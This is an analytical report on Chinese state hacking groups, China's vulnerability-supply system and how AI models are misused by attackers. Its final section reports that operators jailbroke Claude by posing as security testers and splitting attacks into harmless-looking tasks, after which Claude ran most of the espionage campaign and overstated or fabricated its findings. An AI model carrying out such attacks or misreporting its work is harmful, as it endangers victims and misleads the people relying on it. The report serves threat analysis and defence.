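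The group was expert, but Microsoft's carelessness contributed a great deal to its extraordinary success. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed this, then stopped replacing consumer keys after a replacement caused a large outage. It had no automatic warning about old keys. The Board found that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked, and concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft doesn't know when the group discovered that the consumer key worked on business accounts, and suspects the group may simply have tried it.

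### What the intruders did once inside

Salt Typhoon's work after the break-in took more knowledge than the break-in itself. The intruders used the routers' own functions to record traffic, especially administrators' logins to other equipment, which gave them more passwords. They changed routes and set up hidden connections that resembled a phone company's normal ones. They moved from one phone company to another over the links that carriers use to exchange traffic. According to the NSA and its partners, the intruders sometimes broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to check whether anyone had noticed them.

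Cisco Talos found one tool that the group had built itself. It recorded traffic on a distant router, passed the recording through a chain of other machines and tried to delete the logs along the way. Its designer must have understood large networks very well. This skill is less common than phishing, but thousands of engineers at phone companies have most of the underlying knowledge.

Volt Typhoon built almost no tools of its own, because it used those already on its victims' systems and logged in with stolen passwords. Before an intrusion it studied the organisation's network, security measures and key technical staff. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen logins outside working hours, so that the activity would not look odd. Once inside, it did little except make sure it could return. At one victim it probably copied the central password database from three servers over four years.

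A competent system administrator could do much of this. The restraint is unusual, and it depends on the employer as well as the hacker. i-Soon earned its money by delivering stolen mailboxes, and a contractor paid that way could not easily spend five years in a water company's network taking almost nothing but passwords. The employer has to pay a team to wait, keep its instructions consistent and stop its members from stealing things they could sell.

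The BRICKSTORM intruders were good at both building tools and hiding. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Google's Mandiant division had been investigating since March 2025, most notably at law firms and companies that provide software over the internet. Larsen, one of the co-authors, explains in a summary titled *BRICKSTORM* that the intruders often put the BRICKSTORM backdoor on network appliances and on VMware systems, which run many virtual computers on one machine. Ordinary security software often can't run on either.

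They also kept changing the backdoor. CPO Magazine reports that newer versions disguised the names and logic of the program's functions, and DIGIT reports that one sample had a built-in delay timer. According to Larsen, the intruders did not reuse server addresses or other traces that defenders use to recognise a known attacker. Preparing new infrastructure for each victim takes steady work. Larsen also thinks the group probably attacked technology companies partly to help it develop exploits. If so, one break-in could supply material for the next zero-day, making the group less dependent on flaws found by outsiders.

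UNC3886, which is among the most capable groups of intruders on public record, broke into the networks of Singapore's phone companies. The group used rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence deep inside a system, but the companies still noticed the intrusion. Because of the rootkits, defenders had to search the networks comprehensively, and the response took more than eleven months and over 100 people. The intruders took only a small amount of technical data, as far as the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore could establish. They got limited access to critical systems in one instance, but did not get far enough to disrupt services. The authorities found no evidence that they had reached customer records.

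### Could they have done something harder?

An intrusion that began with a default password doesn't show how skilled the state hackers were, because they had no reason to try a more difficult method when an easy one worked.

Even hackers who have zero-days have reasons to use public exploits instead. A zero-day loses value with each use, because a defender may notice it and tell the vendor. Public exploit code is free and more anonymous. Talos points out that attackers of all sorts use it against the Cisco flaws in question, so an investigator who finds traces of it learns little about who broke in.

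What a group does when simple methods fail, or has done elsewhere, can show whether it uses those methods by choice or because it lacks the skill for harder ones. Volt Typhoon is good evidence for choice, since CISA credits it with finding zero-days and also reports that it often used publicly available code. Some of its victims were small organisations with limited defences, against which a zero-day would have been a waste. Chengdu 404, the company behind some of APT41's intrusions, had earlier behaved similarly.

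Storm-0558 switched from a hard method to an easy one after Microsoft cancelled the key it had stolen on 24 June 2023. Almost immediately, Microsoft saw the group sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes. An investigator who had seen only those messages would have taken the senders for ordinary hackers. The group apparently had no second key ready, or did not want to risk using it. This suggests that its ability to forge access to almost any mailbox depended on a rare asset it happened to hold for a while, and that without the key it had to use the same methods as other hackers.

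There is strong evidence that Salt Typhoon had little need for zero-days against its targets. Experts told CyberScoop that the American telephone system was too fragmented for anyone to get a clear picture of the threats, and too big to clear of spies completely. Between February and July 2025, months after the campaign became front-page news, the group still broke into network devices belonging to seven more companies, including Comcast and South Korea's LG Uplus, according to a Recorded Future bulletin described in Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Hackers Still Trying to Break Into Telecoms Across Globe* (2025).

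That doesn't establish that Salt Typhoon had zero-days in reserve. Some details suggest that at least some of its operators were fairly ordinary. One of them ran a command that set a permission to the value it already had by default, and the agencies could not work out why. This looks like someone following a checklist, though experienced administrators type pointless commands too. The operators also reused the same few names for files and access lists across networks, so the agencies could tell defenders to search for those names. The BRICKSTORM intruders avoided such repetition.

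CISA quotes an industry report that some of the Volt Typhoon operators' commands also seemed "exploratory or experimental", because the operators adjusted and repeated them several times. This is weak evidence of poor skill, since people who work on an unfamiliar system with only the tools they find there often need a few attempts.

On balance, how a group gets in is a poor measure of what it can do, unless the target was hard to get into. The hardest thing it has done is a better measure, but if that involved a zero-day, someone outside the group may have supplied it, and incident reports rarely contain enough detail to tell.

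### Is Salt Typhoon one group?

All of this assumes that the names refer to something definite. Slowik (2025) questions this in the title of *Will the Real Salt Typhoon Please Stand Up?*, and security companies disagree about which intrusions to attribute to Salt Typhoon.

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft considered Salt Typhoon the same as two groups that other companies had named earlier, FamousSparrow and GhostEmperor. ESET's *Cyberespionage Attacks by the China-Aligned FamousSparrow Group in the United States* rejects this. ESET, which first described FamousSparrow in 2021, sees few overlaps and many discrepancies between the two older groups. Silent Push's *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841* treats them as one group, adds two more names, and credits the combined group with zero-days.

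Hive Pro's *FamousSparrow's Persistent Hold on Azerbaijani Oil & Gas* (2026) lists Salt Typhoon as another name for FamousSparrow. It describes an intrusion at an oil and gas company from late December 2025 to late February 2026, in which the hackers came back several times through the same unpatched Microsoft mail server.

Estimates of Salt Typhoon's skill therefore depend on which intrusions the name covers. If it means the activity in the joint advisory, its operators know telephone networks very well and have not needed zero-days. Silent Push's definition also includes people who can find or obtain zero-days. Hive Pro's adds people who broke into an oil company by a method that one software update would have stopped.

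The government agencies avoided the problem by not using any company's name for the hackers, so that they could focus on behaviour rather than aliases. CISA (2025) warns that the commercial names may not match the agencies' own groupings one to one. The agencies link even their narrower grouping to at least three companies, according to Decipher's *US Gov Links Private Chinese Firms to Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2025). One company might have employed the network specialists and another the people who ran the checklist.

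Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of splitting one versatile team into several groups, which makes each group look more limited than the team is. Demboski (2024) observed in *Surfacing A Hydra*, a conference talk about the Crimson Palace espionage campaign, that the industry tends to name new groups too freely when calling the activity a "campaign" would do. The activity in that case fell into several overlapping clusters, which also overlapped with at least half a dozen groups that other analysts had already named. Chinese hackers share tools and servers, so it was hard to tell whether the overlaps meant shared staff.

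Labels can also cover long periods. The Cyber Safety Review Board says Storm-0558 has been active since about 2000. A member who was 25 then would have been about 48 at the time of the email theft. Some of the original members may have stayed, but the group's record is probably the work of several generations of staff rather than a single talented team.

### Intrusions that nobody reports

The figures for how long intruders stayed cover only intrusions that somebody found. The average of 393 days for BRICKSTORM leaves out victims that still have the backdoor and don't know it, so the true average may be longer. Missing logs can also make a stay look shorter than it was. Microsoft dated the start of the Storm-0558 intrusion to 15 May 2023, but the standard logs went back only 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier.

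Known cases also overrepresent careless teams, because victims notice their intrusions more often. Suppose careful and careless teams each carry out half of all intrusions, and victims have a 10% chance each year of noticing a careful intrusion and a 60% chance of noticing a careless one. After two years, victims will have found 19% of the careful intrusions and 84% of the careless ones, so careful teams will account for only about 18% of known cases. The percentages are invented, but any large difference in detection rates will skew the known cases in the same direction.

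The email theft nearly went undetected. The State Department noticed it through a custom alert its staff had named "Big Yellow Taxi", which relied on a type of log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. The alert had given false alarms before, and this activity could also have passed for normal, but the staff investigated anyway. Microsoft then found 21 more victim organisations. The State Department might have missed the intrusion if it had bought a cheaper licence or its security team had been busier, and Storm-0558 would then have a less impressive public record.

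Publication adds a bias in the other direction. Security companies write about new or alarming intrusions, partly because such reports attract customers, and they have little reason to describe the hundredth stolen password. Calling an intrusion "highly sophisticated" also makes the investigators look clever and the victim look unlucky. Talos applies the phrase to Salt Typhoon, citing the group's careful choice of targets, deep access, technical knowledge and patience. These are fair reasons, but they mostly concern planning and persistence, and a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the group had methods nobody could have stopped.

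The Board had no product to sell and could question Microsoft directly, which is partly why its account is so much more critical of the victim. Few intrusions are investigated that way. The five cases here are also among the most famous of recent years, so they probably make the average Chinese intrusion look more skilful than it is, though they may understate the skill of the best intrusions because nobody has found those.

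Governments decide how much to release about intrusions. Singapore named UNC3886 in July 2025 but gave no details, and said it would consider whether disclosing more was in the national interest, according to The Record. It published its account in February 2026. The response had by then lasted more than eleven months, so the phone companies must have noticed the intruders by about March 2025, some four months before the public heard anything. Reports about capable hackers who fell short are especially scarce, because a victim who stops an intrusion early has little obligation to tell anyone. Singapore's account is one of the few, and its government could have withheld the details.

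## How exploits and tools pass from their makers to other groups

An incident report can show that a group used a zero-day without showing who found it. In China, a newly found flaw may pass through a ministry, an intelligence service's database, a provincial police department and a contractor before anyone uses it to break in. Chinese law requires some of these steps, but the evidence for others is office gossip.

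### Forty-eight hours to report a flaw

Rules in force since September 2021 give companies doing business in China 48 hours to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether it is in their own products or in ones they use. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, explain how the rules also affect independent researchers. Researchers may not publish an unfixed flaw without coordinating with the product's maker and the ministry, and may not release a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw. They can still tell the maker, but a maker that does business in China must then tell the ministry within 48 hours.

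An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4j flaw in 2021 and reported it to Apache, the foundation that maintains the software, without first telling the Chinese authorities. The ministry suspended its information-sharing work with the company, according to Benincasa.

The deadline matters because software makers often fix flaws quickly. Cary and Del Rosso cite Mandiant data that put the time from report to fix at nine days in 2018 and 2019. A ministry told of a flaw on the second day would have about a week before the fix, which is not long to build a reliable exploit. But some software makers take much longer. VMware needed nearly four months to fix flaws that researchers had demonstrated at the Tianfu Cup in October 2021.

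The ministry is an industrial regulator, but it must pass the vulnerability reports to the police and to China's national computer emergency centre. The centre runs its own database, whose partners are supposed to use the information to protect their customers. Those partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau and Topsec, a PLA contractor that researchers have connected to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem. Organisations with an interest in hacking can therefore see the reports, though nobody has publicly traced a particular report from this database to an attack.

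Cary and Del Rosso accept that the system could help defenders, since security companies that see a report early can look for attacks before a fix exists. They also found signs that some makers never hear about flaws in their products, which could leave those flaws useful to hackers for years. The emergency centre's database used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year, but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had passed the reports to the makers, they should have fixed the flaws, and the database would then have published them. At least one foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported its own flaws to the ministry but received no reports from others.

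### The companies that supply the MSS

The MSS can get vulnerabilities more directly from the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security, which its 13th Bureau oversees. Companies apply to become "technical support units" and accept yearly quotas for submitting vulnerabilities in return for official standing. There were 15 such companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023.

The MSS sorts the companies that submit flaws to its vulnerability database into three tiers. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. It must also report at least ten critical flaws that it sees attackers using. i-Soon was in the lowest tier. According to the BfV, this obliged it to supply at least five new "ordinary" (non-critical) flaws a year and to help with requests such as assessing flaws and analysing data.

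Cary and Del Rosso add up the minimums and calculate that the 151 companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and give the MSS at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. These figures assume that every company meets its quota. The database attributes what it publishes to public sources, so outsiders can't check who supplied what.

The quotas require about 1.6 flaws a year per researcher. Yuki Chen reported an average of about 66 a year to Microsoft from 2021 to 2023. A good laboratory can therefore meet the minimums easily, and companies may supply far more. But not every submission is useful for spying abroad. Benincasa suggests that some of the top-tier companies may study only Chinese products.

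The best evidence that the MSS uses the flaws it receives is statistical. In 2017 Recorded Future found that the database was delaying publication of critical flaws and concluded that the MSS was probably passing them to its hackers. The MSS then removed the historical data. Cary and Del Rosso think it "almost certainly" still evaluates submissions for use in attacks, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. This seems the most likely reading, although none of these sources gives the share of flaws that become working exploits.

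### From the Tianfu Cup to the police in Wuxi

i-Soon was supposed to feed this system, but its managers were more interested in what they could get out of it. After the 2021 Tianfu Cup, chief executive Wu Haibo told his co-founder he had heard that the police had the winners' code, and asked whether i-Soon could obtain it. Risky Biz's *The i-SOON Data Leak* translates the reply as "We can't get them." The co-founder had already asked and learned that the department had given the code to Jiangsu, a rich coastal province. Their contacts traced it further, to the police in the Jiangsu city of Wuxi, according to Bernsen (2024), in *Same Same, but Different*.

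The two men believed that the ministry gave Jiangsu such code every year and left out weaker provinces. They also described several arrangements below the provincial level. A large provincial office might hand out finished tools, or it might ask city branches for a list of targets, break in itself and pass on the access. Cities could also give "semi-finished" flaws to companies to develop, which Wu compared to a group writing assignment.

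The chats fall short of confirming that the contest feeds exploits to the police, though Bernsen regards them as confirmation. They indicate that i-Soon's managers wanted the code, believed that an official route existed and had contacts who could apparently name the city it led to. Neither man had seen the code, and some of what they wrote was explicitly a guess. Bernsen herself warns that the leak reflects the views and sales pitches of a single company.

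It isn't even certain which ministry they meant. Benincasa thinks "public security" probably refers to the MSS, whose officers often use the police as cover. The MSS branch in Jiangsu has a known hacking operation and worked from police buildings. But i-Soon's customers were mostly police, and its managers presumably knew whom they were dealing with.

Attacks after the contests are better evidence that the exploits were passed on. Hackers used an iPhone exploit from the 2018 contest against Uyghurs until Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019. In 2021, attackers used a flaw in Microsoft Exchange three days after a contestant demonstrated it. (The Hafnium campaign earlier that year used different flaws.) Early access is a simpler explanation for such a short interval, though the attackers may have found the flaw independently. VMware announced that researchers had told the Chinese government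 about the contest flaws in its products, as the law required, then retracted the statement.

Even if i-Soon had obtained the code, it might not have been able to use it. HarfangLab reads the chats to mean that the police shared only proofs of concept, and that i-Soon lacked the resources to turn them into reliable exploits. Its managers decided to wait until stable versions "spread". One engineer wrote in 2022 that only four or five people in his department were any good at breaking into networks. i-Soon also paid another Chengdu company, NoSugarTech, for each use of an exploit against the messaging service QQ.

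### Malware with a common supplier

Two groups that use the same malware may be a single team, may trade with each other, or may both buy from the same developer.

The last explanation fits ShadowPad best. It succeeded PlugX, a backdoor that anyone could buy, but the developers sold ShadowPad only to a limited set of customers. Hsieh and Chen, in *ShadowPad*, worked out how the business probably operated after they found a copy of the program that customers used to control the backdoor. The program had a fixed menu of add-ons that customers could not extend. Most of the hundred or so samples they studied contained fewer than nine add-ons, enough to install the backdoor and communicate with it but not to do much else. They infer that customers paid separately for extra functions. An operator could also send add-ons to a victim's machine later, so the samples may understate what some customers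 had.

Hsieh and Chen are more cautious than Chavane about who wrote ShadowPad. They suspect that Tan Dailin either helped develop it or had privileged access to it, because he had worked with PlugX's author since 2005 and his group sometimes used a special version of ShadowPad.

From 2019, ShadowPad spread well beyond its first known users. Secureworks' *ShadowPad Malware Analysis* found it in activity by groups affiliated with the MSS and others affiliated with the PLA, some of which apparently served the PLA's regional commands. Contractors also seem to have passed tools among themselves. HarfangLab reports that a screenshot of i-Soon's Linux malware contains the name "TreadStone", which American prosecutors had identified as Chengdu 404's program for controlling the Winnti malware. This fits the chats in which i-Soon's managers discussed borrowing someone else's Linux malware.

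Using the ShadowPad backdoor is weak evidence of an intruder's skill. Trend Micro investigated ShadowPad attacks on at least 21 companies in 15 countries, where the intruders exploited weak passwords and bypassed extra login checks. In some cases they then installed ransomware. An investigator who saw only the backdoor might have credited the intruders with the skill of its developer. *Activity Clusters PurpleHaze and ShadowPad*, a notice from the Singapore regulator IMDA, reports that a breach linked to ShadowPad also affected a logistics company that handled equipment for SentinelOne's employees. If the intruders chose that company as a way to reach SentinelOne, they planned well, but investigators can't tell whether they did from the malware alone.

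### Firewall exploits from Sichuan

The clearest public account of exploits passing from researchers to several groups comes from Sophos, a security company whose firewalls Chinese hackers attacked for years. Sophos usually sees only the victim's end of an attack, but in this case it also secretly installed monitoring software on the devices the attackers were using for research. Sophos' *Hunter Versus Spy* (2024) says the monitoring let the company stop several attacks early and obtain custom exploits before the attackers could use them widely. The company also obtained a bootkit, malware that starts before the operating system and is therefore hard to remove.

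Sophos traced some of the attacks to an adversary with links to the Double Helix Research Institute, part of a Chengdu company called Sichuan Silence. Sophos has high confidence that people in the Sichuan region were developing exploits and that several state groups received them. These groups got in the same way, but Security Affairs' *Sophos details five years of China-linked threat actors’ activity targeting network devices* quotes Sophos's conclusion that they had different "objectives, capabilities, and post-exploitation tooling".

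The victims were mostly in South and Southeast Asia. According to Sophos' *Pacific Rim*, they included nuclear energy suppliers, a military hospital and the airport of a national capital. Sophos also found overlaps with the methods of Volt Typhoon, APT31 and APT41. Overlapping methods don't prove that the same people were involved, particularly if the groups shared a supplier. Sophos has stronger evidence that exploits were developed in Sichuan, because it was watching the devices used to develop them.

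Sophos also suspects that Chinese researchers found many of the zero-days and reported them to both the products' makers and the government. Benincasa thinks such double reporting is likely in general, since the law requires researchers to report to the government and bug bounties pay them to report to the makers. A researcher could therefore help fix a product and unknowingly help somebody attack it in the meantime.

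### How long a good exploit stays with a few groups

Microsoft fixed the Exchange flaws in early March 2021, about two months after Hafnium's earliest known use of them. Some other groups probably had the exploit before the fix, so it stayed with few users for at most about two months after that first known use. Hafnium may have had it earlier without anyone noticing.

Sharing an exploit raises the risk of discovery. Suppose each group using it has a 10% chance per month of exposing it. With one group, the chance of exposure within six months is 47%. With five groups whose chances are independent, it rises to 96%. These percentages are invented, and the real risk is probably higher because a weaker group is more likely to make a mistake that exposes the exploit for everyone.

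An exploit loses most of its value once the flaw is fixed, so an intelligence service has reason to keep a good one to itself until it expects a fix, then share it freely. The Exchange case fits this pattern. So does a campaign described by IMDA, in which the attackers used flaws in Ivanti's remote-access gateways just before the flaws became public. But a sudden spread just before a fix could have other causes. Cary and Del Rosso mention that Microsoft warns security companies in many countries about important flaws it is about to fix, and one of those companies could leak the information. An attacker could also notice another group's exploit on a server and copy it.

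Counts of zero-days are weak evidence of how many good exploits China has. Mandiant reported that Chinese state-linked groups nearly doubled their use of zero-days between 2020 and 2022, and used more than any other country's groups. Microsoft thought the 2021 reporting rule was a likely cause of an increase it observed, though it had less than a year of data. The count then fell, although the rule stayed in force. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* attributes 12 zero-days to China in 2023, five in 2024 and ten of the 104 found in use worldwide in 2025 up to the time of writing.

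Recorded Future suspects China is saving its best exploits for a crisis. It points out that the network of supplier companies has grown while public disclosures have declined, and that hackers can still do much of their ordinary spying with known flaws. It also concedes that analysts may be missing zero-days or failing to identify who used them. The yearly numbers are so small that a few missed cases could account for the whole drop.

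A stockpile is also hard to maintain. A product's maker may fix a flaw without knowing that anyone was saving it, or remove the affected code in an update. A service that wants twenty good exploits ready for a war therefore has to keep finding replacements. This makes the supplier quotas more valuable than their modest size suggests, and gives an intelligence service a reason to stay on good terms with its best researchers even when it has plenty of exploits.

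### What sharing does not pass on

Sharing can almost eliminate the skill gap between operators for one step of an intrusion. An operator with a finished exploit for a particular firewall can get through it as well as the person who discovered the flaw, if the victim runs an affected version and hasn't installed a fix. With ShadowPad, he doesn't have to write his own backdoor either. In the arrangement that i-Soon's managers described, a city police officer might not need an exploit or a backdoor, because the provincial office would break in for him.

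However, operators usually get less than the maker had. They may receive an exploit late, when organisations that install fixes quickly are already safe. A proof of concept needs more work, and even a good exploit can stop working after an update. Somebody has to keep adapting the exploits, and most operators can't do that themselves. Bernsen told Lawfare that vulnerability research is highly manual and its products do "not necessarily scale", which is why she worries about the number of people China can assign to it.

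A shared exploit also doesn't come with knowledge of which employee's mailbox matters, how the victim's administrators normally behave, or when to stop copying files. If a security team notices something odd an hour after the break-in, a skilled operator may recognise the danger and withdraw, while an unskilled one carries on and loses the access, and perhaps the exploit too. Some of this can be taught, and AI models may become another source of help.

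Groups that receive exploits also depend on the people who supply them. A strong group whose exploit stops working can look for another flaw or try another way in. i-Soon had to ask its contacts for help and waited when they couldn't provide it.

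## What AI companies' records show about attackers' skill

A hacker who can't get help from his contacts can now ask an AI model. If he uses a commercial one, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, his requests go through the company's computers, where its investigators may notice them. Unlike people who investigate a break-in afterwards, AI companies can sometimes watch a hacker prepare an attack, and they can see which parts he wanted help with.

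### 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done with Claude and matched it to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which are types of action such as phishing or copying saved passwords.

The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues picked them because their records held enough detail to identify techniques, so the sample probably over-represents people who used Claude a lot and asked openly for what they wanted. The study does not separate Chinese accounts from the rest.

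Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening its user seemed, how much Claude contributed, and how much harm the user did or could have done. The score is meant to show which cases deserve defenders' attention, and it does not predict whether an attack would work.

Most users wanted help with work done before a break-in. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more low- and mid-skill users asking for help inside live networks.

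### Sixteen techniques or twenty

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people in the study used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does highly technical work for people who lack the skill.

The count of techniques is weak evidence for this claim, though the claim may be true. ATT&CK has one entry for guessing passwords and one for exploiting a public-facing server, regardless of how much skill the exploit took. Storm-0558's theft of American officials' email would probably produce a short list, because a group that can forge login tokens needs to do little else, while an unskilled criminal who tried everything he had read about would produce a long one. The study also has no comparison group from before hackers had AI, when the difference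 between skilled and unskilled hackers might have been just as small.

The study also counts only what people asked Claude to help with. An expert who writes his own exploit and gives Claude the boring parts could end up with a similar count to a beginner who needs help with everything. Anthropic judged people's skill partly from their activity on its own services, so someone could look more skilled because Claude had done good work for him.

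Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. The correlation for the number of techniques was similar, at 0.27. Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. But Guru and colleagues write that such activities carry the highest risk weight in their scoring, so this result may partly reflect that weighting.

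The 832 may include no elite researchers like Yuki Chen, and one or two would hardly change any of these averages, even the figure for the "most skilled".

### An espionage campaign that Claude mostly carried out

One group in Anthropic's records shows how little can be learned from counting techniques. GTG-1002, which Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored, used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many.

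Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

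The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They had also built a framework that split each attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate on their own. Claude scanned a target, looked for flaws, wrote an exploit and tested it, then reported to a human, who decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, it collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. A human made the final decision on what to take.

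Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, a break-in, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the human for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the theft of a database, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the human for 5 to 20 minutes. If the human's shortest time in each example matches Claude's shortest, and the longest matches the longest, one operator could supervise roughly 18 to 30 such jobs at once.

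He would probably have managed fewer in practice, because he couldn't trust the results. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Somebody had to check everything, and an experienced operator would have spotted a false finding sooner than a beginner.

Outsiders had doubts about the account. The Record noted that Anthropic had not explained why it linked the group to Beijing. In the comments under *AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025), a reader discussed a critic's request for technical traces that defenders could use to find the attack in their own networks. Anthropic saw only the group's use of Claude, so the 80 to 90% figure is too high if the operators did other work by hand or with another model.

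The campaign doesn't clearly show whether GTG-1002's hackers were elite or ordinary. They overwhelmingly used free tools that security testers use, and Anthropic saw little advanced exploit development. The group built the framework that connected those tools to Claude. That took good software engineering, a much more common skill than finding flaws in an iPhone. Anthropic also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations, and those teams may have been more or less skilled than the people Anthropic watched.

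### Undergraduates looking for zero-days

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group, GTG-10007, that used Claude for work that elite researchers usually do. Anthropic thinks the group's members probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates at a school of computing. One of them had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at Qi An Xin, where some of i-Soon's employees had hoped to work. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but names no state employer.

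The group loaded software from network and security devices into a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into something closer to what a programmer wrote. Claude looked for possible flaws, wrote exploits, tried them on copies of the product in the group's lab, and revised them until they worked. The search continued while the group's members were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

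The MSS's top-tier suppliers must each submit at least 35 flaws a year. At a dozen findings a month, the Changsha group would reach that number even if only a quarter of its findings were real. But that month may have been unusually productive, and the MSS also requires some of the 35 to be critical.

The group seems to have done less with its discoveries. It targeted about fifty organisations, including foreign governments, but concentrated its hands-on intrusions exclusively on victims in China. (It did obtain citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency, perhaps through one of its automated workflows.)

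Anthropic argues from such cases that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The Changsha case supports this claim only if the students could not have found the flaws without Claude, and nobody outside the group knows whether they could have. A student who has an internship at a security company and can automate the analysis of firewall software may have been on his way to becoming an elite researcher anyway.

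### Closing the gap or multiplying it

AI might narrow the skill gap between ordinary and elite operators by doing what ordinary operators can't do themselves. Or it might multiply what everybody produces, including the elite, and keep the gap.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary hacker finds one serious flaw a year and an elite researcher finds 60. If AI finds another 50 for each of them, their totals rise to 51 and 110, and the researcher's lead shrinks from sixtyfold to about twofold. If AI instead makes each of them ten times as productive, their totals rise to 10 and 600, and the lead is still sixtyfold. The two cases would look different to an outside observer.

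If AI mostly helps ordinary operators, contractors like i-Soon should no longer need to ask their contacts for exploits. Groups that never had zero-days should start to have them, and a few people should account for a smaller share of bug reports. If AI mostly helps elite operators, the groups that already had zero-days should have many more of them. Weaker groups should do more of the phishing and password theft they did before, and only the few who could already break into the hardest targets should be able to do so.

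The best evidence that AI raises attackers' skill is a lone French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's September report. He got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he tracked, and used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in how the website software WordPress reinstalls itself. His success rate looks better than GTG-1002's, but he went after political parties, media organisations and think tanks, which are usually easier to break into than major technology companies.

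Google has seen Chinese hackers use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes a suspected Chinese attacker who was particularly interested in cloud systems he seemed not to know well. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that hackers experimented with an add-on for Claude Code containing lessons from more than 85,000 real flaws, which the Chinese bug-reporting site WooYun had collected between 2010 and 2016. A model with this add-on can approach code more like an experienced researcher, so work that skilled people published years ago may now help people who never learned to do it.

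There is also good evidence that AI multiplies what skilled groups can do. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report already had its own malware and phishing platform. It used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected the malware and to rebuild it when they did, which saves a capable group the work of replacing exposed tools. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relay devices that hide where an attack comes from.

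Anthropic's cases can't settle the question, because it chose the most notable ones and says they aren't typical. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports a narrower claim by Google that AI lets smaller groups work at a scale usually associated with larger ones. The evidence supports that claim well, but it is much less clear that smaller groups can now break into targets that only the best could before.

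### Which abilities are becoming cheap

Attackers' use of AI is probably most advanced in building tools. Two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude to develop malware, and 84% used it to avoid detection, most often by disguising files.

AI is quickly making routine break-in work easier. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reliably carry out attacks that would take a person about three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, could handle 30-minute attacks when it was released. The institute limited how much text the models could produce, and they completed longer attacks when it raised the limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Three hours is far less than the two months Chen Liang spent preparing for Pwn2Own,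 but a contractor probably spends much of the day on jobs that take three hours or less.

Finding new flaws is also becoming easier, at least for people with the best models. Guru and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The security firm Calif used a leading model to break through Apple's defences, which are among the strongest anywhere. Calif's staff are professionals, so their success is better evidence of what AI does for experts than for beginners. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believed hackers had developed with AI. The hackers were criminals, and their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication but still required a valid password.

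Chinese operators may get these abilities later than the institute's results suggest. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models, so the attackers in its September report used weaker ones. The best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by some months, but many are free to download. On that estimate, a group in Chengdu could soon privately run a model about as good as those the institute tested in spring 2026. The Changsha operators used Claude despite the risk that Anthropic would catch them, which suggests they thought the alternatives at the time were worse.

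There is less evidence that AI has made it easier for attackers to be patient. At its peak, GTG-1002 sent several requests a second, whereas Volt Typhoon tends to do almost nothing for years. A group could instruct a model to work slowly, but somebody would still have to know what normal activity looks like in the target network and decide when to stop. People also still do most of the planning. Models can draw up a company's organisation chart and list its suppliers, but in the cases Anthropic reported, humans chose the targets and reviewed the results.

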